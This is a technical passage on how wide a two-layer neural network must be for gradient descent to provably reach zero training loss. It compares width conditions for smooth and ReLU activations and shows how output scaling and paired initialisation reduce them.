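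These conditions resemble the one for output weights in a two-layer network. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) obtained the counterpart of md ≥ n for smooth activations. Their result requires the number of weights between the last two hidden layers to exceed n by logarithmic factors, so about √n neurons per layer can suffice. It also requires that no layer be much wider than the one before it, counting the input as a layer, so the input dimension must be at least of order √n.

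All of these results on deeper networks assume random data from well-behaved distributions. For ReLU networks, Karhadkar and colleagues instead assume that the inputs lie on the sphere with pairwise separation δ. They require a first layer of width of order nd³/δ⁴, up to logarithms, and later layers that do not grow in width. The smallest eigenvalue is then at least of order δ⁴/d³, again up to logarithms, compared with δ²/d³ for the two-layer network.

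## Deriving the width condition for smooth activations

The convergence theorem requires 4Lr0 ≤ σ0², and kernel concentration gives σ0² ≥ a²λ/2 once the network is wide enough. We still need to bound L, the rate at which the Jacobian changes, and r0, the initial error. The argument requires an activation with bounded slope and curvature, |φ'(z)| ≤ B and |φ''(z)| ≤ M for all z. Softplus has B = 1 and M = ¼. The ReLU has no finite M because its slope jumps at zero.

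### How fast the Jacobian changes

Let the weights of neuron j move from w_j to w_j + Δ_j, and let δ_ij be the resulting change in the activation's slope at input x_i. The slope changes by at most M per unit change in its argument, so |δ_ij| ≤ M|x_i·Δ_j|.

To bound the change of J in spectral norm, take any vector v of length 1 and look at the change in Jᵀv. The part that belongs to neuron j changes by

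(a/√m) b_j Σ_i v_i δ_ij x_i.

Since the inputs have length 1, the sum has length at most Σ_i |v_i||δ_ij|. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at most the square root of Σ_i δ_ij², and

Σ_i δ_ij² ≤ M² Σ_i (x_i·Δ_j)² = M²‖XΔ_j‖² ≤ M²‖X‖²‖Δ_j‖².

Adding up the squared changes of all m parts gives at most (a²M²‖X‖²/m) Σ_j ‖Δ_j‖², and the last sum is the squared distance that the weights have moved. Therefore

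L ≤ aM‖X‖/√m.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove the same bound in their 2019 paper using Schur's inequality for entrywise products.

The factor 1/√m appears however the movement is split among the neurons. Suppose the weights move a total distance R. If only one neuron moves, its slopes can change by order R, and its block of columns in the Jacobian has the coefficient a/√m, so the Jacobian can change by order aR/√m. If all neurons move equally, each moves R/√m, so each block changes by order a/√m × R/√m. The m blocks combine like perpendicular vectors, which multiplies this by √m and again gives aR/√m.

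The neurons' contributions to the outputs, by contrast, add up directly. If every neuron moves R/√m in a helpful direction, each changes the output by order a/√m × R/√m, and the m changes add up to order aR at any width. A wide network can therefore change its outputs by a fixed amount while its Jacobian hardly changes.

The bound is exact for the activation z²/2 and the single one-dimensional input x = 1. The Jacobian entry for neuron j is then (a/√m) b_j w_j, which is linear in the weights, so J changes by exactly a/√m per unit of weight movement.

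### The initial error

At the start, the output on input x_i is a sum of m independent terms (a/√m) b_j φ(g_j), where the g_j are standard normal. Half of the signs b_j are +1 and half are −1, so the means of the terms cancel. The variance of the output is a² times the variance of φ(g), which the Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds by B². Over all n inputs, the vector f of initial outputs therefore satisfies

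E‖f‖ ≤ √(E‖f‖²) ≤ aB√n.

The balance of the signs matters. If they were all +1, a softplus network would start with outputs of about 0.81a√m, which is 81 for a = 1 and 10,000 neurons. The initial error would then grow like √(mn), and its √m factor would cancel the 1/√m in L. Independent random signs are enough, because the mean they leave in the outputs is only of order a.

A bound on the average isn't sufficient, since training starts from one particular draw of the weights. Gaussian concentration fills the gap. If a function of independent standard normal variables changes by at most k per unit of distance, it exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most e^(−t²/(2k²)). The outputs change by at most ‖J‖ per unit of distance, and ‖J‖ ≤ aB‖X‖ everywhere, because K is an average of the matrices a²D_jXXᵀD_j and no entry of D_j exceeds B in size. Setting t = δaB√n gives

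r0 ≤ ‖y‖ + ‖f‖ ≤ ‖y‖ + (1 + δ)aB√n

with probability at least 1 − e^(−δ²n/(2‖X‖²)). For labels of order 1, the right-hand side is at most a constant times (1 + a)√n.

In the running example, ‖X‖² is about 17.3, so the bound with δ = 0.5 fails with probability at most 0.07%. The bound is loose for softplus because it allows a variance of 1, while softplus has a variance of about 0.27. With a = 1 and labels ±1 independent of the weights, r0 is about √(1.27n) ≈ 36, while the bound is 2.5√n ≈ 79.

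### The width condition

All three quantities can now go into the theorem. Let C be the constant in r0 ≤ C(1 + a)√n. Replacing L and r0 by their upper bounds and σ0² by its lower bound makes the requirement 4Lr0 ≤ σ0² stricter, so it is enough that

4 · (aM‖X‖/√m) · C(1 + a)√n ≤ a²λ/2.

Solving for the width gives

√m ≥ 8CM · ((1 + a)/a) · √n ‖X‖/λ.

At a = 1 the middle factor is 2, and squaring yields

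m ≥ 256 C²M² · n‖X‖²/λ².

For random data with n ≥ d, ‖X‖² is of order n/d. If λ stays above a constant, multiplying both sides by d leaves

md ≥ constant × n².

One factor of n comes from the squared initial error, and the other comes from ‖X‖² through the bound on L. The smallest eigenvalue is squared because the theorem limits L to a multiple of σ0², which is of order λ. Since L falls only like 1/√m, m must grow like 1/λ² to meet this limit.

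For gradient descent with finite steps, the condition L r0 ≤ σ0²/4 becomes L r0 ≤ σ0²/16, so the required width is 16 times larger but scales in the same way.

### The 2019 theorem

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi state this result as Theorem 2.1. They fix the output weights at ±‖y‖/√(mn), so the output scale is a = ‖y‖/√n, which is of order 1 when the labels are. Tying the output scale to the labels makes the condition independent of the labels' units. If all labels become ten times larger, L and r0 each grow by a factor of ten, so Lr0 and σ0² both grow by a factor of one hundred.

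The theorem uses one constant B for both the slope and the curvature, and replaces λ by its Hermite bound μ²σ_min²(X∗X), where μ = E[gφ'(g)]. It requires

√(md) ≥ c (1 + δ) (B²/μ²) κ n, with κ = √(d/n) ‖X‖/σ_min²(X∗X),

where c is a numerical constant. This is the width condition above after taking square roots and multiplying by √d. The number κ is typically of order 1 for random data with n between d and a small multiple of d². Gradient descent with step size 1/(2a²B²‖X‖²) then reduces the squared error at every step by at least the fraction

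μ²σ_min²(X∗X)/(32B²‖X‖²),

and the whole path of the weights is at most a constant times r0/(aμσ_min(X∗X)) long. All this holds with probability at least 1 − 1/n − e^(−δ²n/(2‖X‖²)).

Corollary 2.2 applies the theorem to softplus and inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, with d ≤ n ≤ cd². If √(md) ≥ Cn, then with high probability

‖r_t‖ ≤ 3(1 − c_1 d/n)^t ‖y‖,

and the weights never move further than a constant times √n from the start. The number of steps needed to reach a given relative accuracy is thus of order n/d, times the logarithm of that accuracy. The movement is small compared with the starting weights, whose total length is about √(md). In the running example with md = n², and without constants, the weights move a distance of 32 from a starting point of length 1,000.

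The text discussing these results twice misstates the condition as the square of the number of parameters exceeding the number of training examples, n. The formulas and the abstract instead require the square root of the number of parameters to exceed n. The misstated condition would allow 32 weights for 1,000 examples, which is fewer than the 100 weights of a single neuron in 100 dimensions and far below the 1,000 weights needed to make K invertible. Eftekhari, Song and Cevher (2019), in *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks*, cite the corollary correctly, as requiring the number of weights to be quadratic in the number of samples.

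For a fixed data set, the proof shows that the probability of success tends to one as the width grows, although the theorem as stated does not. Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* that the theorem cannot guarantee zero error with a probability approaching one, even at infinite width, because it includes a fixed failure probability of 1/n. The 1/n comes from the matrix Chernoff bound at the smallest permitted width, and that bound falls exponentially as the width grows. The other term in the failure probability vanishes if δ increases in proportion to √m, which the proof allows.

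The paper extends the theorem to stochastic gradient descent, which needs on the order of n²/d steps, times the same logarithm. The stated width condition is the same as before, but the width actually required depends on the desired probability. A 90% guarantee requires the stricter condition L r0 ≤ σ0²/160, and because the width grows with the square of the constant in the denominator, the network must be 100 times as wide.

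Bartlett and colleagues get a width condition of the same order for gradient flow on Gaussian inputs, without needing n to be below d². If the Hermite coefficients of the activation are nonzero up to degree ℓ, their theorem covers n up to d^ℓ. At a = 1 it again requires md to be much larger than n², which they note is significantly stronger than requiring more weights than examples.

### Where the extra width goes

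The matrix Chernoff bound shows that the Jacobian's smallest singular value is large at initialization if the width is of order ‖X‖² log n/λ, which is about n log n weights for random data. To keep it large during training, the proof requires a width of order n‖X‖²/λ², which is greater by a factor of n/(λ log n). So for a network with 20 times as many weights as examples, the smallest singular value may well be large when training begins, but the proof cannot rule out that it becomes too small before the error reaches zero.

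The same gap appears in recent work that does not confine the weights to a small ball. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise and weight decay to gradient flow, and uses the noise to control how far the distribution of the weights can drift from its starting point. The paper shows that a width of order n, up to logarithmic factors, gives the kernel a good smallest eigenvalue at initialization. For two-layer networks with the usual unscaled outputs, its convergence theorem needs a width of order n², again up to logarithmic factors. The constant noise also leaves a small positive loss.

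### What more samples do

Adding training examples raises r0 and lowers σ0. It also adds rows to X, which can increase ‖X‖ and therefore the bound on L, but cannot decrease either.

The table below shows the combined effect for softplus at a = 1, with random inputs in 100 dimensions and labels ±1. The values of σ0 are the infinite-width estimates √λ, computed the same way as the earlier estimate λ ≈ 0.014, and are rough for the largest sample size.

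| Samples n | r0 | ‖X‖ | σ0 | n‖X‖²/λ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 3.2 | 0.14 | 12 million |
| 1,000 | 36 | 4.2 | 0.12 | 90 million |
| 2,000 | 50 | 5.5 | 0.08 | 1.4 billion |
| 4,000 | 71 | 7.3 | 0.035 | 150 billion |

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 samples multiplies the required width by 15, and going from 2,000 to 4,000 multiplies it by about 100. If λ stayed constant, each doubling would roughly quadruple the width. The growth is faster because λ for softplus drops sharply as n approaches 5,050, the rank limit of X∗X. The corollary's condition n ≤ cd², with a small constant c, keeps n well below this limit.

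### The running example with the paper's constants

If we ignore constants and treat λ as 1, the condition md ≥ n² requires a million weights in the running example. That is a width of 10,000, compared with the 10 neurons required by parameter counting.

The proof in the 2019 paper contains an explicit inequality, which in terms of the width is

m ≥ (32B(1 + (1 + δ)B))² · n‖X‖²/λ².

Take B = 1, as the paper does for softplus, with δ = 0.5, λ = 0.01 and ‖X‖² = 17.3. The bracket is 32 × 2.5 = 80, and the result is 6,400 × 17,300 × 10,000, or about 1.1 × 10¹² neurons. The factors have the following origins:

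| Origin | Factor in the width |
|---|---|
| n‖X‖², the scaling with the data | 17,300 |
| 1/λ² | 10,000 |
| The constant 1/16 in the theorem for gradient descent | 256 |
| The bound r0 ≤ 2.5√n | 6.25 |
| Using λ/2 instead of λ for σ0² | 4 |

By the matrix Chernoff bound, about 160,000 neurons are enough at the same λ to make the smallest singular value large enough at initialization. Guaranteeing that it stays large enough during training takes about seven million times as many.

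The guaranteed speed is just as pessimistic. The squared error falls by at least a fraction λ/(32‖X‖²) ≈ 0.000018 per step, so reducing the error a hundredfold, which means reducing the squared error 10,000-fold, could take about 510,000 steps.

Much of the numerical constant comes from convenience. The curvature of softplus is at most ¼, not 1, which by itself reduces the width by a factor of 16. Gradient flow needs only L r0 < σ0²/2, and at such widths σ0² is close to λ. With these improvements, the direct estimate r0 ≈ 36 and λ ≈ 0.014, the condition becomes

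√m > 2M‖X‖r0/λ ≈ 5,300,

or a width of about 28 million. The proof has lost a factor of about 40,000 without any new idea, but the network is still 2,800 times as wide as the rule without constants suggests.

The remainder is mostly the factor 1/λ², which is about 5,000 for λ = 0.014. Marreddy and Liu attribute both the excessive widths and the slow guaranteed rates to the worst-case labels that such proofs must cover, so better constants cannot fix the problem.

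### A sharper bound on L

The factor ‖X‖ in the bound on L is also partly avoidable. The proof bounded the length of Σ_i v_i δ_ij x_i by the sum of the individual lengths. This bound is tight for n identical inputs, where ‖X‖ = √n, but loose for inputs that point in many directions.

To do better, write δ_ij = s_ij (x_i·Δ_j) with |s_ij| ≤ M. The sum is then XᵀCXΔ_j, where C is the diagonal matrix with entries v_i s_ij. These entries form a vector of length at most M, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the spectral norm of XᵀCX is at most Mτ, where

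τ² = the largest value of Σ_i (x_i·u)⁴ over all vectors u of length 1.

The rest of the proof goes through unchanged and gives

L ≤ aMτ/√m.

Because (x_i·u)² is at most 1, τ is at most ‖X‖, and it can be much smaller. If u points along one of the inputs, that input contributes 1 to the sum. When the inputs are random, each of the others contributes about 3/d² on average, and together they add only 0.3 in the running example. Standard estimates for random matrices show that no other direction makes the sum larger by more than a constant factor, so τ stays of order 1 as long as n is at most of order d².

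With τ in place of ‖X‖, the width condition for such data becomes m of order n/λ², and the number of weights is of order nd instead of n². Ignoring constants, the running example needs 1,000 neurons instead of 10,000. In the version with improved constants, the required width falls by at most a factor of 17, because τ is never below 1, and stays above 1.6 million. Song and colleagues also obtain a width linear in n, up to logarithms, for networks in which both layers train, when d is at least of order √n. At d = √n, this is n^(3/2) weights. The singular value still needs only about n log n weights to be large enough at the start, so even the sharper bound requires more weights, by a factor of order d/log n, to keep it large enough during training.

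## Adapting the proof to ReLU

The width condition for smooth activations does not cover the ReLU, because a ReLU network's Jacobian jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off for one of the inputs. For a single neuron with the one-dimensional input x = 1, the Jacobian entry is ±a/√m when w > 0 and 0 when w < 0. If w moves from 0.001 to −0.001, the entry changes by a/√m over a distance of 0.002, or 500a/√m per unit of movement. Starting w closer to zero makes this ratio arbitrarily large, so the Lipschitz constant L is infinite and the condition 4Lr0 ≤ σ0² can never hold.

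These jumps can reduce the smallest singular value. In the earlier example with four ReLU neurons, K had eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.3. The neuron with weights w = (1, −2) is active on x_1 = (1, 0) but not on x_2 = (0.8, 0.6), where w·x_2 = −0.4. Moving its weights by slightly more than 0.4 in the direction of x_2 activates it on both inputs, and the smallest eigenvalue of K jumps from 0.3 to 0.21.

Most of the convergence proof still works for ReLU. For gradient flow, it used L only to show that J stays within σ0/2 of its starting value while the weights are in a ball around θ_0, and any other way of bounding this change would also work. When one neuron switches between active and inactive on one input, J changes by only a/√m, so a large change requires many switches. Proofs for ReLU therefore bound the number of switches.

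### Counting the neurons that can flip

Suppose a neuron starts at w and moves by at most R. Since x has length 1, w·x changes by at most R, and its sign can flip only if |w·x| ≤ R at the start. But w·x is a standard normal variable, whose density is nowhere above 1/√(2π), so

P(|w·x| ≤ R) ≤ 2R/√(2π) ≈ 0.8R.

In a network of width m, about 0.8Rm neurons at most can flip on a given input.

The event |w·x| ≤ R depends only on the starting weights. This matters because the trained weights are not independent of the starting weights. The count covers every way of moving the neurons by at most R, including the way training moves them.

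To turn the count into a bound on the Jacobian, let F be the largest number of neurons that flip on any one input, and let Δ be the n by m matrix of slope changes, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. The change in J, multiplied by its own transpose, is

(a²/m) (ΔΔᵀ) ⊙ (XXᵀ).

Schur's inequality has a counterpart for the largest eigenvalue: that of A ⊙ B is at most the largest diagonal entry of B times the largest eigenvalue of A. The i-th diagonal entry of ΔΔᵀ is the number of neurons that flip on x_i, so

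‖J − J_0‖ ≤ a‖X‖√(F/m),

as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed in their 2019 paper.

If every neuron moves by at most R, the Jacobian changes by at most about a‖X‖√(0.8R). This bound grows like the square root of R, which for small R is much larger than the bound proportional to R that a smooth activation gives. Since σ0 ≈ a√λ, the change stays below σ0/2 as long as R ≤ λ/(3.2‖X‖²). In the running example, λ ≈ 0.14 for the ReLU and ‖X‖² ≈ 17.3, so each weight vector may move by up to about 0.0025, compared with a starting length of about 10.

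### The proof through the kernel

Du and colleagues had used the flip count in 2018, but on the kernel K instead of the Jacobian. Their network has a = 1 and random output signs. Their proof for gradient flow has four steps. Here ε is the allowed failure probability, which they call δ.

The first step uses the entrywise Hoeffding bound described earlier to show that if m is at least of order n² log(n/ε)/λ², the smallest eigenvalue of K at initialization is at least ¾λ.

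Next they bound the change in K when no neuron moves further than R. Entry (i, k) changes by at most the fraction of neurons that can flip on x_i or on x_k, which averages at most 4R/√(2π) ≈ 1.6R. Summed over all n² entries, the average change is at most 1.6n²R. By Markov's inequality, the sum exceeds 1.6n²R/ε with probability at most ε. The spectral norm of a matrix is never larger than the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ/2 if

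R ≤ 0.157 ελ/n².

The third step bounds how far each neuron travels. While the eigenvalue is above λ/2, the error satisfies ‖r(t)‖ ≤ e^(−λt/2) r0. Neuron j moves at speed at most

(1/√m) Σ_i |r_i| ≤ √(n/m) ‖r‖,

and integrating over all time gives a total movement of at most 2√n r0/(√m λ). (The paper omits the factor 2, which does not affect the scaling.) The neurons share the work of fitting the labels, so each one moves less in a wider network, while the permitted distance R does not depend on the width.

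The last step is the same contradiction as in the smooth proof, and it shows that no neuron ever reaches distance R if 2√n r0/(√m λ) < R, or

m > 4n r0²/(λ²R²).

Here 1/R² is of order n⁴/(ε²λ²), and another use of Markov's inequality bounds r0² by a multiple of n/ε. The required width is therefore of order

n⁶/(λ⁴ε³).

Four of the six factors of n come from the bound on R, one from the speed of the neurons and one from the initial error. For the running example with a failure probability of 1%, R is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and, leaving out its constant, the formula gives a width of 3 × 10²⁷ neurons.

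With finite steps, a neuron can cross its boundary in the middle of a step, so the outputs no longer change by exactly −ηKr. For each input, Du and colleagues separate the neurons that cannot flip within distance R from those that can. The outputs of the safe neurons change linearly. For the others, the proof uses only the fact that the ReLU never changes by more than its argument does. Since few neurons can flip, the result is

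‖r_{t+1}‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ + C ηn²R/ε + η²n²) ‖r_t‖²

for some constant C. If R is a small multiple of ελ/n² and the step size η a small multiple of λ/n², the bracket is at most 1 − ηλ/2. The rest is induction over steps. If the error has shrunk at this rate so far, the steps of each neuron add up to at most 4√n r0/(√m λ), which is still less than R for a wide enough network, so the error shrinks at the same rate in the next step. The width is again of order n⁶/(λ⁴ε³).

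To check the mechanism, Du and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. In the wider networks, the loss fell faster, a smaller percentage of neuron-input pairs changed sign, and the maximum distance any neuron moved was smaller, all consistent with the proof. However, even linear regression could have fitted these labels, because the inputs had as many dimensions as there were samples.

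### Bounding the Jacobian instead

Much of the n⁶ comes from adding up the entries of K one by one. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi avoid this sum by using the spectral bound on J. They also track the total distance that all the weights travel together, rather than the movement of each neuron.

Pick a number s. With probability at least 1 − ne^(−s/6), no input has more than s neurons with |w_j·x_i| < s/(2m), because only about 0.4s such neurons are expected. Now suppose that training flips 2s neurons on some input. At least s of them started with |w_j·x_i| ≥ s/(2m), and each of these had to move at least that far. Together they moved a distance of at least

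√s · s/(2m) = s^(3/2)/(2m).

If the weights as a whole move less than this, then on each input fewer than 2s neurons flip, and J changes by at most a‖X‖√(2s/m).

Gradient descent with finite steps also needs a new convergence theorem, because the proof for smooth models used L to compare the Jacobian at one step with its average J̄_t along the segment to the next. The replacement compares both of them with the Jacobian at the start. It assumes that σ0 ≥ 2α, that ‖J‖ ≤ β everywhere, and that J stays within α/3 of J_0 at every point within distance 3r0/α of θ_0. Then J̄_t and J_t are both within α/3 of J_0, which gives

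r_tᵀJ̄_tJ_tᵀr_t ≥ ½‖J_0ᵀr_t‖².

This is enough for the usual argument to show that, with any step size η up to 1/(3β²), each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − ηα² and the weights never leave the ball. J̄_t exists even though J is discontinuous, because the ReLU is continuous and its change along a segment is the integral of its slope.

For the random network one can take α = a√λ/(2√2). Choosing s = mλ/(200‖X‖²) keeps the change in J below a√λ/10, which is less than α/3. The weights may then travel a distance of

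√m λ^(3/2)/(5,700‖X‖³),

and the theorem needs 3r0/α ≈ 8.5 r0/(a√λ). The output scale is a = ‖y‖/√n, as in their theorem for smooth activations, so r0 is of order a√n. The allowed distance exceeds the required one when

m ≥ C n‖X‖⁶/λ⁴.

For smooth activations the condition was m ≥ C n‖X‖²/λ². Both lower bounds on m have the form (n/λ) × (‖X‖²/λ)^k, where k is 1 for smooth activations and 3 for the ReLU. The factor n/λ is the order of the squared distance that the weights travel.

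For random inputs with d ≤ n ≤ cd², ‖X‖² is of order n/d and λ is at least a constant, so m must be of order n⁴/d³, compared with n²/d in the smooth case. Ignoring constants and λ, the running example needs a million neurons instead of 10,000. As with smooth activations, the proof guarantees that the error falls by a constant factor every n/d steps, up to constants. The earlier kernel proof guaranteed this only every n²/λ² steps. In the running example, again without numerical constants, n²/λ² is about 51 million, while the bound from this proof, ‖X‖²/λ, is about 124.

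Constants and λ make the width far larger. With λ = 0.14, n‖X‖⁶/λ⁴ is about 13 billion, and the constants in the proof raise it above 10²⁰. Most of that is slack. Keep the per-neuron approach of Du and colleagues, but bound the speed of a neuron by (a/√m)‖X‖‖r‖ and use the spectral bound for J. Under gradient flow each neuron then moves at most 4‖X‖r0/(a√m λ). This stays below the limit λ/(3.2‖X‖²) if

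√m > 13 ‖X‖³r0/(aλ²),

which has the same scaling and gives about 3 trillion neurons for a = 1 and labels ±1. The smooth condition with improved constants asked for 28 million, at the much smaller λ of softplus.

For inputs that are only known to be δ-separated, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi insert their bound λ ≥ δ/(100n²) and obtain

m ≥ C n⁹‖X‖⁶/δ⁴.

The theorem holds for every separated data set, but the required width scales as 1/λ⁴, so a weak lower bound on λ makes it very large. In the running example, where the closest inputs are about 1 apart, the formula gives 5 × 10³⁰ neurons even with C = 1. The later hemisphere bound of Karhadkar and colleagues shows that λ is at least of order δ² for fixed dimension. Using it would replace the factor n⁹/δ⁴ in the width with n/δ⁸, up to logarithms.

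### Sharper concentration

Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, stay with the kernel proof and tighten its probability estimates. They lower the width from n⁶/(λ⁴ε³) to

n⁴/λ⁴ × log³(n/ε).

The improvement has two parts. First, the flips of different neurons are independent, so by Bernstein's inequality the fraction of neurons that change any given entry of K is at most 3R, except with probability e^(−mR/10). This bound holds for all n² entries at once and removes the powers of 1/ε that Markov's inequality introduced. Second, the proof bounds the spectral norm of the change in K by the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is at most 3nR, instead of by the sum of the entries, which is of order n²R. The permitted movement per neuron rises to λ/(64n), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the running example, or 10,000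 times the earlier value.

The step from n⁶ to n⁴ does not use the matrix Chernoff bound, although an earlier title of the paper credits it. The proof does use the matrix Bernstein inequality to estimate K at initialization, which replaces the condition m ≥ n² log(n/ε)/λ² with one that depends on how much a single neuron's contribution varies. This does not lower the final width requirement, because training needs a much larger width than the estimate does.

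Going below n⁴ requires assumptions about the data. The first is a number α that bounds the spectral norm of D_jXXᵀD_j − Σ, the deviation of one neuron's kernel from its mean, for every neuron. Song and Yang use it to bound the speed of a neuron by √(α/m)‖r‖ instead of √(n/m)‖r‖, which gives a width of order n³α/λ⁴, up to logarithms. The second is a number θ for which |x_i·x_k| ≤ θ/√n for every pair of different inputs. The off-diagonal entries of K are then small, and so are their changes. With both assumptions the width becomes

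n²α(α + θ²)/λ⁴,

again up to logarithms. If α and θ are constants, this is the n² that the paper advertises.

For perpendicular inputs, α = ½ and θ = 0. In a test with 100 random inputs in 20 dimensions and 1,000 random neurons, the deviation that α bounds never exceeded 6, although it could in principle be as large as 100. But θ is more restrictive. Once n is at least twice d, some pair of inputs must have an inner product of order 1/√d, so θ can stay constant only if d is at least of order n. For random data with n larger than d, α is of order n/d and θ² is of order n log n/d, so the condition becomes n⁴/d², up to logarithms, which is a factor of d worse than the n⁴/d³ of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi.

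For n inputs of length 1, ‖X‖² is at most n, so the condition n‖X‖⁶/λ⁴ scales no worse than n⁴/λ⁴ even without further assumptions on the data. However, the kernel proof gives an explicit, logarithmic dependence on the failure probability, while the Jacobian theorem as stated allows a failure probability of about 2/n at any width.

Song and Yang close their introduction with two open problems, which they credit to Yin Tat Lee. The first is whether a width of order n, up to logarithms and data-dependent quantities such as λ, is enough for ReLU networks. The second is whether it is enough for the number of weights, md, to be of this order.

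### Following the neurons' outputs instead of their slopes

All these proofs have to count flips because they rely on the hidden weights, whose Jacobian contains the slopes. The matrix Φ of the neurons' outputs, which governs the training of the output weights, changes continuously even for the ReLU. Moving the hidden weights by a total distance D changes Φ by at most ‖X‖D, however many neurons flip.

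Polaczyk and Cyranka (2022), in *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks*, build a proof on this fact for networks in which both layers train. The hidden weights' contribution to the kernel has no negative eigenvalues, so they drop it from the lower bound, and the error then falls at a rate of at least the squared smallest singular value of Φ. They still have to bound how far the hidden weights move. To do so they derive an inequality for the integral of the square root of the loss over time, and show that this integral stays bounded if the starting values satisfy a simple condition. For random inputs on a sphere from a broad class of distributions, with d between a fixed power of n and n itself, the condition holds with high probability when

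m is of order n^1.25, up to logarithms.

Ignoring constants, this is about 5,600 neurons in the running example, compared with a million from n⁴/d³. The older condition requires fewer neurons only when d is larger than about n^(11/12), which is 560 for 1,000 samples.

Training the output weights alone converges at a width of order n, up to logarithms, by the earlier bound on Φ. The extra factor n^0.25 therefore comes from letting the hidden weights move too. The result gives little information about whether the hidden weights could fit the data by themselves.

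The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so gradient flow is not strictly an ordinary differential equation. Polaczyk and Cyranka also address this problem, which the other proofs mostly skip. They allow any slope between 0 and 1 at zero, show that solutions exist, and prove that every solution reaches zero loss. They then show that stochastic gradient descent stays close to such solutions if its steps are small enough. The theorem does not specify how small, so it gives no bound on the number of steps. Razborov's *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) also studies two-layer ReLU networks in which both layers train, possibly at different rates.

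### Inputs in three dimensions

The width formula n⁴/d³ holds only when n is at most a small multiple of d². It therefore does not apply to 1,000 inputs in three dimensions, where it would give 37 billion neurons before constants. The general condition n‖X‖⁶/λ⁴ still applies, but λ now shrinks as the sample grows.

For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere in fixed dimension, ‖X‖² is about n/d, so n‖X‖⁶ is of order n⁴. The earlier bounds put λ between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithms, and probably near the upper end. Raising 1/λ to the fourth power adds between 8/(d−1) and 16/(d−1) to the exponent of n:

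| Input dimension d | Exponent of n in the width, if λ is at the upper end | Exponent of n in the width, if λ is at the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 11 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 4.08 | 4.16 |

In three dimensions, doubling the number of samples thus multiplies the required width by at least 256. For 1,000 samples, ignoring constants, n‖X‖⁶/λ⁴ is about 4 × 10²² at the upper end of the range for λ and 4 × 10³⁴ at the lower end. Parameter counting gives a minimum of 334 neurons. With only the general bound λ ≥ δ/(100n²) and a closest pair at a distance of order 1/n, the required width would grow as n¹⁶.

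The widths needed at the start of training and throughout it also differ much more than in high dimension. If λ is of order 1/n, a width of order n² log n makes the smallest singular value large enough at the start, by the matrix Chernoff bound. Keeping it large enough until the error reaches zero takes a width of order n⁸.

The sharper kernel proof gives the same exponents as the Jacobian proof here, since ‖X‖² ≈ n/3 is within a factor of three of its maximum. The original kernel proof gives exponents that are each larger by 2. The n^1.25 result does not apply, because it requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as some power of n.

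## Reducing the width by changing the output scale, the initialisation or the trained layers

The widths derived so far apply when the output scale a is 1, all neurons are initialised independently and only the hidden weights train. Some changes to this set-up remove most of the required width.

### A larger output scale

Multiplying the network's output by a multiplies its Jacobian by a. So σ0² grows like a², while L grows only like a. For a smooth activation, the condition 4Lr0 ≤ σ0² then holds if

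4 (M‖X‖/√m) (r0/a) ≤ λ/2,

where M is the bound on the activation's curvature. Only the ratio r0/a matters. Another way to see this is to write the network as a·g, where g is the same network at output scale 1. Since

½‖ag − y‖² = (a²/2) ‖g − y/a‖²,

training the scaled network on the labels y amounts to training g on the labels y/a. The larger a is, the smaller the labels and the less far the weights have to travel.

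This works only if the initial error doesn't grow with a. With independent neurons it does, because the initial outputs are of order a. For softplus and labels ±1, r0²/a² is about n(1/a² + 0.27), which falls from 1.27n at a = 1 towards 0.27n as a grows. The required width is proportional to r0²/a², so raising a from 1 reduces it by at most a factor of 4.7.

### Starting from zero output

This obstacle disappears if the network's initial output is zero. To arrange this, we draw only m/2 weight vectors at random, give their neurons the output sign +1, and add an exact copy of each neuron with the output sign −1. Each pair then contributes a(φ(w·x) − φ(w·x))/√m = 0 for every input x, so r0 = ‖y‖. The gradient pushes the two copies in opposite directions. When the +1 neuron has moved to w + u and the −1 neuron to w − u, for a small u, their joint output is about 2aφ'(w·x)(u·x)/√m, so the pair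 can still fit labels.

The two copies in each pair have the same slopes, so the starting kernel is that of m/2 independent neurons. Parameter counting now gives md ≥ 2n, or 20 neurons in the running example, and the matrix Chernoff bound also requires only twice the width.

Bartlett and colleagues combine the paired start with the scale in their Theorem 5.4. Their condition for a = 1, described earlier, is a special case, and the assumptions on the inputs and the activation are the same. Let ā stand for a if the neurons start in pairs, and for a/(1 + a) if they start independently. If

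md ≥ C n log n  and  ā ≥ C n/√(md),

then with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−n/C) the loss falls exponentially to zero. The first condition keeps the Jacobian's smallest singular value large at the start, and the second keeps it large during training.

With paired neurons, a large enough a always satisfies the second condition, so n log n weights are enough. With independent neurons a/(1 + a) never reaches 1, and md must exceed a multiple of n² whatever the scale. For the running example, with all constants dropped, the second condition requires these output scales:

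| Width m | Smallest a, paired neurons | Smallest a, independent neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | none |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | none |
| 10,000 | 1 | none |
| 20,000 | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | 1 |

At a width of 100, the network has 10,000 weights. This is just above n log n ≈ 6,900, so the first condition also holds, and a = 10 is enough.

The constants change these numbers but not the size of the gain. For softplus with the cautious value λ = 0.01 and the gradient-flow condition 4Lr0 ≤ σ0², the proof requires about 900 million independent neurons at a = 1. With pairs, the matrix Chernoff bound requires 320,000 neurons to make the smallest singular value large at initialisation, and at that width a ≈ 47 is enough to keep it large during training.

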